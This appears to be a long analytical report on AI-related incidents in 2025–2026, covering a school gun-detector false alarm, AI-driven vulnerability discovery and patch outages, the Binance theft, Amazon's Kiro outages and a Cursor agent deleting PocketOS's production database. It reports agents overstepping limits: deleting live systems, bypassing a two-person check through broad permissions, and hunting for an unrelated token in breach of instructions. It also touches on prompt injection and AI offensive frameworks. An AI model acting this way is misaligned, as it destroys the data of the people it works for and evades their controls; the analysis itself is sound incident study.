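The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) has a machine-written explanation that the software's erroneous alert "directly led to" the handcuffing. "Directly" is wrong, because officials had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. The entry is dated October 24, four days before the district published its timeline.

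Omnilert, by contrast, maintains that the system worked as designed when it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, likewise said that it "did what it was supposed to do", according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. They have a point, since a detector that refers doubtful images to people will refer some harmless ones. But the design also includes the messages people receive, and Matthews reports that the inspector general thought these could contribute to missed cancellations.

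A person at the scene might not have made this mistake. The software searches individual frames for suspicious shapes, whereas someone near the benches could have watched Allen eating from the bag and had no reason to wonder what he was holding. Omnilert's reviewers and the principal saw only the camera's images. The reviewers forwarded the alert, and the principal reported it after watching the video. The software had already marked the object as a possible gun, which may have influenced them, although the district's reviewers saw the same marking and dismissed the alert almost at once.

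The number of alerts matters more than how unusual this one was. According to the inspector general, the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required the district to notify the police. Matthews adds that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged.

These accounts don't include the report's exact totals, so I assume 3,000 alerts in two years to illustrate the scale. In that case, the software would have flagged about 75,000 objects, and fewer than 30 alerts would have needed the police. The district would have had to cancel at least 2,970 alerts, even though 3,000 alerts across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted is only about one per camera every six years. If one cancellation in 1,000 failed to reach somebody who then called the police, there would be about three incidents like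 Kenwood.

Neighbours would probably not report thousands of imaginary guns in two years, so the substitution test also points to the software when we consider how often the false alarms occurred. Kenwood was close to a joint failure, because the weak procedures made each false alarm dangerous and the detector produced far more false alarms than people would have. However, some of the procedures were as new as the detector.

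The lawsuit cites the inspector general's report for its claim that more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, this does not follow from the finding that fewer than 1 percent needed the police, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if the claim were true, it would not show that the detector was bad, because guns very rarely appear in front of school cameras. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 guns and 10 million harmless objects pass the cameras in a year, and that a detector catches 9 of the guns and wrongly flags one harmless object in 10,000. It will raise 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alerts will be false.

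The complaint also says that Omnilert's software gave a 90 percent probability that Allen had a gun. If so few alerts need the police, a 90 percent score cannot mean that nine in ten such alerts involve a real gun, unless scores that high are very rare. A reviewer who read the score as a 90 percent chance of a gun would greatly overestimate the danger.

There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for the system in the usual sense, such as false alerts per hour of video, and no published count of the guns it has missed. Judging whether Omnilert has set its alert threshold sensibly would require both figures, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that the system was running and failed to identify the attacker's handgun before the shooting began.

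### What changed afterwards

Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, called for a review soon after the incident. He told The Baltimore Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points". On October 28 the district and the police announced that they would remind staff which messages were for awareness only and would remind resource officers of the procedures for after school hours. Administrators with concerns about an alert were to contact one of two executive directors in the central office. The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

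The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Switching to the app looks the most useful because it is the only change that might make a cancellation harder to miss, while the others depend on people remembering a rule in what they believe is an emergency.

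The district had another false alarm on November 7, two days after a staff safety meeting. Police searched Parkville High School and found no weapon. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident involving Omnilert.

The district's contract with Omnilert, worth $2.6 million over three years, runs until 2027. The students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, where a dispatcher would see them before sending officers. The district's announced changes do not include this.

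## Old software flaws found by AI, and the outages of November 2026

Some of the weak procedures at Kenwood were as new as the gun detector. Flaws in old software are easier to date, because the code's revision history usually shows when a programmer introduced them. Many predate any AI model that could have found them, and the systems they cause to fail may not contain any AI.

### How AI tools came to find flaws in bulk

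Each publicly reported software flaw gets a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

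Programmers could always find such flaws by reading code, but few had time to read much of it. Language models are now good at finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the AI vulnerability reports that open-source maintainers received went from mostly worthless to good.

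Some of the flaws are missing controls. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Anthropic's model Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that were silently switched off. An organization that relied on one of these protections lacked a control it thought it had.

Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of all these flaws, a share that has held steady, according to VulnCheck. But the total has doubled, so the number of flaws in use has doubled too, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a smaller rise found by Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the networking company Cisco. Published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37 percent. The two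 companies' figures probably differ because they rely on different lists of attacks, but both show that attackers are using more flaws than a year ago.

### The queue for repairs

After a model reports a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it, someone has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has sped up the search far more than these later steps. In six months Anthropic's models found over 29,000 candidate flaws, and its staff managed to review about 6,000 by hand.

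The next delay is with the maintainers. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it reports to open-source projects. A VulnCheck review of that ledger counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In September the figures were 202 and 2,096 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The number of reported flaws more than doubled in about two months, while maintainers finished 15 repairs.

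The count of 217 repairs is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger may also be out of date. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVE entries, and maintainers often wait until a fix is ready before they publish an entry. Not every report needs a security fix, however. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. But even if the number of repairs were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would still be open.

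A fix protects only the organizations that install it. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, by Talos's count, and issued 1,415 in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

Delaying a patch is risky because the patch reveals the flaw it repairs. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use language models to do this. Installing a patch quickly is also risky, because it changes software that was working and other programs may depend on the behaviour it changes. The usual precaution is to try the patch on a copy of the system first, which takes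 time. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff "don't always have time to fully test every update".

To illustrate how this leads to outages with invented numbers, suppose a company installs 100 fixes a month, and one in 1,000 causes an outage despite testing. It will have about one such outage a year. If it installs 1,400 fixes a month and tests them just as carefully, it will have about 17. If its staff also cut the testing short and the failure rate doubles, it will have about 34, half of which would have happened even with careful testing.

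In the spring, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI exposed flaws that had built up over decades, The Record reported.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November

In one week in November 2026 several large systems failed, and many people suspected hackers or AI. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the companies, too, maintained there was no evidence of a cyberattack. (Someone did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected that to the outages.)

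Microsoft's outage came first, on November 11 or 12 depending on the account, and cut off email and other Microsoft 365 services around the world for most of a day. Microsoft traced it to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, describes a fault from an earlier capacity upgrade that lay dormant until a later network change exposed it. This is almost exactly what Reason meant by a latent condition. Microsoft said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents". It did not say what the summer fix was for, but a capacity upgrade like the one Roda describes would not normally be a security patch.

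On November 13 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router began flooding other routers in the air traffic control network with data. The FAA's backup communications did not help because they ran on the same network. Officials did not link the outage to SMART, an AI planning system that the agency had expanded to the whole country three days earlier.

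JPMorgan Chase's payments slowed down on November 16, and the bank blamed a software bug. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches had caused the "banking outages", and the *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs had told Congress the same. Both explanations can be true, since a patch can contain a bug or trigger one. But JPMorgan has publicly mentioned only the bug, so the evidence linking its slowdown to patching is second-hand.

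The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) has the clearest link to flaws found by AI. On November 17 the agency lost an internal network for classified messages "during scheduled routine maintenance". AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and an alert in October had urged everyone to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

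Officials tied one of the four outages to AI-driven patching by name and another through intermediaries, while the other two followed ordinary network changes. In McMillan's *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, similarly distinguished "ancient" systems such as the FAA's from the newer pressure that AI creates.

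The FAA's outage would have happened the same way without AI. A backup on a separate network would do the most to prevent another, since the next faulty router may fail in some other way. At the NSA, if a team of people had found the PHP flaws, the alert would have been just as urgent and the patch just as likely to go wrong. But AI makes such alerts more frequent, so this old kind of failure happens more often.

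A strict editor could still classify the NSA outage as an AI incident, since without the AI there might have been no alert that month. The OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm, might even require it. I would leave the outage out, or at least separate it from cases in which an AI system did something wrong, because the AI tools here found real flaws, as their users wanted.

People in the industry disagree about whether anyone is at fault. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the situation "a failure of implementation", because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Steinhauer sees a phase that companies have to go through, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix their old code, and Talos also expects the surge to level off. This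 seems plausible for any one generation of models, but there could be several peaks, because a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed and programmers keep writing new code. Shah's complaint holds in either case. The disruption may be unavoidable, but whoever approves a patch should know which systems it will affect.

### Faster attacks and the Binance theft

Attackers adopted the new tools more slowly than the people looking for flaws did. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. But on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

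*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarizes the agency's findings. Attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers built them for red teaming, in which an organization has its own defences attacked to test them. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working unaided, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failed attempts, and they cost little to run on many targets. However, they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

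The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were "new or novel", and that the tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said organizations had tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and use at scale.

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, fits this account less well. On October 29, 2026, hackers took cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion. According to Binance, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, they used a fake job interview, then a tampered developer tool, then one of Binance's internal AI tools. Of these, the interview was the old part, which The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) calls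 a well-known technique.

The new part of the attack was that the hackers hijacked Binance's own AI tool, but how new this was depends on how they did it. They may have used prompt injection, which would be a new mechanism. Or they may have used the tool from a computer they already controlled, as an intruder might use any powerful internal account. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, mentions a compromised employee computer alongside the tool, which fits the second possibility better but doesn't rule out the first. In both cases, the damage depended on what Binance had allowed the tool to access.

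Speed explains little of the Binance theft. The breach began in June and spread through September and October, so the company had months to notice it. The theft itself took minutes, but cryptocurrency transfers are quick with or without AI.

### When speed defeats a control

Many controls work only because attackers are slow. Suppose an employee accidentally exposes a key, a code that gives one program access to another, and the company searches for exposed keys on a fixed schedule. The company is safe if it finds the key before attackers do. The table gives the chance that attackers find it first, assuming that the exposure happens at a random moment between two searches and that attackers are equally likely to find the key at any time after that. The numbers are invented.

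| Attackers' average time to find the key | Company searches yearly | Company searches daily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9% | 0.03% |
| 1 week | 98% | 7% |
| 10 minutes | Nearly 100% | 99% |

If attackers take much longer to find a key than the gap between the company's searches, doubling their speed only doubles a small risk. The searches fail as a control once attackers need less time than that gap. This happens between the first and second rows with a yearly search, and between the second and third with a daily one. The NCSC says attackers can now find a forgotten key "in minutes" when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that relied on a yearly search would move from the top row to the bottom, where even daily searches would hardly help. A key that opens nothing important, however, poses about as little risk in the bottom row as in the top.

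A small company with poor security may also have been safe because breaking in was not worth paying a skilled person for a week. The best recent evidence on cost comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many recommended practices and, unlike AISI's earlier tests, had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, or about $11 an hour. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

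This result is some evidence against the claim that AI gives attackers only speed. A week after its finding about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two are compatible, because the finding describes what criminals were doing with cheap models that autumn, while the post responds to a leading model with its safeguards switched off. But Zero Energy's basic defences had not been neglected. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says only that it did not place the attack paths "intentionally", so the models may have used ordinary set-up mistakes of the kind that real networks also contain.

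Skilled human hackers also form hypotheses and build tools, so none of this is strictly a new failure mode. That matters little to a company that only unskilled attackers had ever targeted, because it now has to plan for skilled attacks that almost anyone can afford. "Nothing new but speed" fairly describes the mechanism, but it is a poor basis for judging whether last year's controls are still enough.

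Patches fix software flaws, but a faulty patch can cause an outage. If testing a patch takes three days and attackers need ten to work out the flaw behind it, a company has time to test first. If attackers need only one day, the company has to choose between installing an untested patch and leaving a known flaw open. A failed patch can stop a bank's payments, while attackers lose little from a failed attempt. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less helps however fast attackers become. Patching within hours leaves little time for testing, so it is safe only for an organization that can try a patch on a few machines first and undo it quickly if they fail.

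## Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

People chose the changes behind most of the November 2026 outages, even where AI had made a change more urgent. In December 2025, an AI agent reportedly chose a change that caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents computing power to other companies. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one of which involved bad advice from an AI tool. The Financial Times (FT) reported both stories, largely from unnamed employees and internal documents. Amazon blamed "user error" each time and accused the newspaper of getting the facts wrong.

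### The December interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working in mainland China. According to GeekWire, four people told the FT that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that AWS both uses and sells, change the system. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", presumably meaning the servers and settings that the service ran on.

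Deleting an environment can be a reasonable way to repair it. Engineers often describe a cloud system in a template, and when a copy of the system breaks, rebuilding it from the template can be quicker than finding the fault. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement of this kind. Customers would not notice this on a test copy, but on the live production system they use, the service may be down until the rebuild finishes.

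The day after the FT's report, Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. The role therefore apparently let Kiro bypass the two-person check.

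Amazon also stressed that the event was small, affecting one of hundreds of services in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. Quinn objects that Cost Explorer went down across AWS's entire mainland China network. By either account, customers could not see their spending for half a day, though their own systems kept running.

The FT's sources described a second outage, linked to another Amazon tool called Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides agree that it happened but disagree about which division it affected.

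Little is publicly known about the first event. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. By contrast, AWS published a timeline exact to the minute for its much larger outage in October 2025. Companies seldom publish reports on half-day faults in minor services, so the lack of one here is not suspicious in itself. But it leaves anonymous employees as the only source for what the agent did.

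### Whether an engineer would have done the same

Amazon mainly argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual change. This is right about access, and AWS's own history supports it. Netflix went down for hours on Christmas Eve 2012 because an AWS developer had accidentally deleted important data, GeekWire reported at the time. The developer had unknowingly run a maintenance process on production data. AWS explained that this access should have needed fresh approval each time, but that someone had wrongly made it permanent. In 2017, an authorized employee following an established procedure entered one part of a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

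The substitution test also covers how often a person would do the same thing, and Amazon's argument is weaker on this point. The employees in 2012 and 2017 didn't mean to remove what they removed. If the FT's sources are right, Kiro planned the 2025 deletion, so the fair comparison is with an engineer who decides to scrap a faulty live service. The Verge's writer, who admits to not being an engineer, guesses that one would do this only in the most dire circumstances. That seems right for an engineer who knows the system is live. An engineer who mistook it for a test copy might well delete it, and if Kiro made the same error, its mistake would look much like the one in 2012. The public accounts don't include what information Kiro had about the environment.

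Amazon told the FT that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". This would be true if agents with the same permissions as engineers were no more likely to take such a step. Amazon is well placed to compare the two because it uses many of both, but it has published no figures. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and told the FT that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

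Amazon called the problem both "user error" and "misconfigured access controls", and the second phrase describes it better. If any engineer with any tool could have made this mistake, Johnston's original test would excuse the user. "User" may mean whoever configured the role, but even then, the company had let one person's mistake give an agent the power to take down a live service.

By the history test, this type of defect is old at AWS. After the 2012 deletion, the company began requiring approval for each access to the data involved, a protection it said it already used elsewhere. It is harder to tell when the role behind the December interruption got its excess permissions. If it had them before Kiro's release in July 2025, the interruption was a joint failure. If engineers set up the role so that Kiro could work, the weakness was a latent condition introduced with the AI.

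Amazon's main fix was to require peer review for production access, which changes the organization but doesn't make Kiro less likely to delete things. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review whether or not AI is involved. The review would prevent more if it covered each deletion, because someone who approves a colleague's access for the afternoon won't see what an agent deletes an hour later. Amazon didn't specify in its statement whether reviewers approve access or individual deletions.

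Quinn objects that reviews need people, and Amazon has been laying people off. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports roughly 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 the following January. Developers elsewhere already skip checks. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so has an interest in the result, 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it.

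Reviewers will probably also have more work to check. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon offered developers a system for running several Kiro agents at once, "without active supervision", on jobs such as investigating incidents and moving software between systems. Permission limits scale to more agents better than reviewers do, because if no role an agent can use allows it to delete a production system, nobody has to notice the attempt in time.

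### The March outages and the deleted reference to AI

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in early March 2026, Roytburg writes, citing the Financial Times. In the longest, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon attributed that outage at the time to "a software code deployment", according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the outages. The FT obtained a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single mistake broke a great deal. The note connected the trend with "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other things. It listed new uses of generative AI as a contributing factor and said that safeguards for them "are not yet fully established", according to Tom's Hardware.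 Before the meeting, someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the note, according to the FT, which saw both versions.

Amazon answered that the outages were unrelated to each other, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because it blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. It also said that AWS was not involved in the outages, that the meeting was routine, and that the FT had already corrected some of its first claims.

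The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The note covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers only outages from about one week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", because it includes changes that an engineer types by hand after asking an AI tool for advice.

The dispute about approvals may also come down to wording. The FT reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to get two reviews before changing any of 335 important retail systems. Such a rule applies to all changes to those systems, with or without AI, so Amazon's denial could be accurate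 even though AI-assisted changes also got more scrutiny.

The deletion from the meeting document is hard to interpret. Someone may have removed an embarrassing fact, or may have corrected the draft after finding that AI was involved in only one of the outages to be discussed. The passage about missing safeguards is better evidence, because managers wrote it for colleagues before the public argument began. It describes an organizational weakness, though one that came with the new tools. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, gave Rogelberg an explanation consistent with the passage, saying that AI assistants produce code faster, which can disrupt how a company writes, checks and releases it. If he is right, AI could contribute to a run of outages even if its code were no worse than an engineer's.

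### How an AI tool can hide the age of information

Information becomes outdated when the thing it describes changes. Outdated information is harder to prevent than a typing error, because a check on the day it was written would have found nothing wrong. The Kenwood principal acted on outdated information when she reported an alert that three people had already cancelled.

Internal wikis are especially prone to becoming outdated. An engineer who changes a system may not know which pages describe it, and a page's author may have moved to another team or left the company. An outdated page doesn't harm its author, so the person with the best reason to correct it is usually a reader it has just misled.

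An engineer who opens an old page can notice its age in several ways. The page may show the date of its last edit, mention a program the company has since retired, or include an instruction that looks odd today. Someone may have commented that the steps no longer work. An AI tool that answers questions from company documents typically searches for passages on the same topic as the question and passes them to a language model, which writes a new answer. Those passages can be years out of date, but unless the designers make the tool pass on the date, the engineer reads a fluent new answer with no sign of their age. The tool may also find pages that nobody would have found by browsing, so a page that was harmless for years can begin to mislead people.

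Amazon has not said whether its tool showed the engineer where the advice came from, or what the wiki page looked like. If the page had no date and seemed normal, an engineer who read it directly would probably have made the same mistake, and by the substitution test the fault would lie with the wiki. If the page had a warning at the top, the tool hid something that most readers would have seen. The word "inferred" also leaves open that the page never contained the advice, and that the tool extended the page's content to a case its author had not considered. Human colleagues also pass on outdated advice, so the mechanism is not strictly new, but an engineer can ask a colleague when they last did the job.

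Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* puts more of the blame on the model, calling the episode a "wiki hallucination" and attributing it to language models' lack of real understanding. But a hallucination usually means something a model made up, and Amazon describes an inference from a real page. Better understanding would help only if the page gave some clue that it was out of date.

Wharton's advice to make agents cite up-to-date sources is sound whichever explanation is right. Correcting the one page prevents an exact repeat. Giving every page an owner and a review date would prevent more, and so would showing the source and its date beside each answer. Dates are an imperfect guide, though, because a ten-year-old page about an unchanged system is still correct and last month's page may already be wrong. Releasing each change to a few servers first would help most, because a mistake would then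 do little damage before someone noticed, whatever its cause.

This last repair suggests a sympathetic reading of "unrelated to AI", which is that Amazon treats the problem most worth fixing as the cause. Here that problem was how easily one error spread across the site. This is a good way to choose a repair, but it describes the event poorly, because by Amazon's own account the engineer was following the tool's advice. The AI Incident Database's editors ask only whether a system played an important role, so they would have good grounds for including the event.

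### Who gains from each label

A company that sells an AI tool gains when people call an incident "user error", because the customer gets the blame instead of the product. If people blame a rogue AI, the company using the tool gains, since fewer of them ask who gave the AI access or why nobody had tested the backups. PocketOS, whose database a coding agent deleted, would have that second incentive. Amazon had both incentives in December, because it sells Kiro and was also using it on its own service, and it called the incident user error.

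The people who disagreed with Amazon had interests too. The employees who talked to the FT probably knew the systems well, but blaming the agent also protected their colleagues from blame during a period of layoffs. Reporters could expect a story about an AI that deletes things to attract more readers than one about a permission setting. According to GeekWire, the FT's report spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a technology news site, before Amazon responded.

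Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, makes the fullest case against Amazon. He argues that it cuts staff, presses the remaining engineers to use AI, and then blames them for supervising the AI badly. He says the company calls AI's successes innovation but attributes failures to human error. He also points out that AWS usually handles outages well, with a short notice or a frank report, and cannot recall it ever publishing a demand that the FT correct a story about a routine one. He objects to how Amazon reacted, but doesn't think that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that the outages were unusual.

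Later events support part of this. In November 2026, Amazon announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a new product (Goldberg, 2026, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*). If Amazon credits agents with a whole product, it is hard to treat an agent's part in an outage as a coincidence. But Goldberg's title also credits the engineers who built the agents, and Amazon could consistently divide blame the same way, between the agent and the people who set it up. Amazon has also slightly eased the pressure to use AI. Its revised guidelines for software engineers emphasize results for customers over how much AI the engineers use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*).

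Quinn shows that Amazon applies a double standard, but Amazon could still be right about what went wrong. The changes it made are better evidence of what it thought the problem was than its own account is. The known changes are peer review, staff training, updated guidance and the code safety reset, all of them organizational. This suggests that Amazon did see access and review as the weak points. But these may just have been the quickest things to change, since altering how readily a model deletes things takes longer.

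The label also matters for later research. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) includes both versions of the December event, but the automated classification lists "AI" as the main cause, files the event under "lack of capability or robustness", and doesn't mention the role. The entry even lists Cost Explorer, the service that went down, as one of the AI systems implicated.

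## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database

Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted anything in December. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. PocketOS and its hosting company both published accounts, so most of the chain of causes is public. Much of it consists of missing controls, which are hard to notice because a system works normally until somebody makes the mistake that the missing control would have caught.

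### Nine seconds in April

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the April 24 deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at the hosting company Railway.

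To do that it needed a token, a code that lets a program act on an account. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command using the token, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

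The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What Railway recovered and changed

Press reports often mention a 30-hour outage. The figure comes from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. The service was therefore down for less than 30 hours, but the most recent three months of data were missing for longer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days.

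Railway turned out to have a second set of backups, stored offsite in case a data centre fails. It restored the data "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. So for most of those two days the data was recoverable and PocketOS did not know it. It is unclear why. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper and complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. A day later, Crane wrote that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out.

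Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume through the web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but it immediately erased volumes that programs deleted through the API, the interface for software. Railway now waits 48 hours in both cases and also delays deleting the backups. It plans to make clearer how much access each token gives.

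Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access to the account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, though he conceded that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Crane seems to be wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to one environment, but he has a point about limiting them to certain operations. Apart from a system for outside apps, Abdelwahab listed no token that could change domains but not delete volumes. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to that service might have allowed the same deletion.

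### Which links were old

The table sorts seven links in the chain into pre-existing, new and joint.

| Link | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The token's scope | Pre-existing | Railway's easiest set-up route gave full access, whoever was going to use the token |
| The token's storage in a file | Probably pre-existing | Developers did this long before agents, but Crane does not say whether the file is older than his use of Cursor |
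| No confirmation step or delay | Pre-existing | The API had always carried out deletions at once, for scripts too |
| Backups on the same volume | Pre-existing | Railway's documentation already warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| The guess that only the test system would be affected | Joint | People also confuse test and live systems, and the token worked on both |
| The search for a token | Joint | People borrow credentials too, perhaps less often, and this token happened to open everything |
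| The breach of written instructions | New | The instructions were there to restrain an agent, and whether a model follows them depends on its training |

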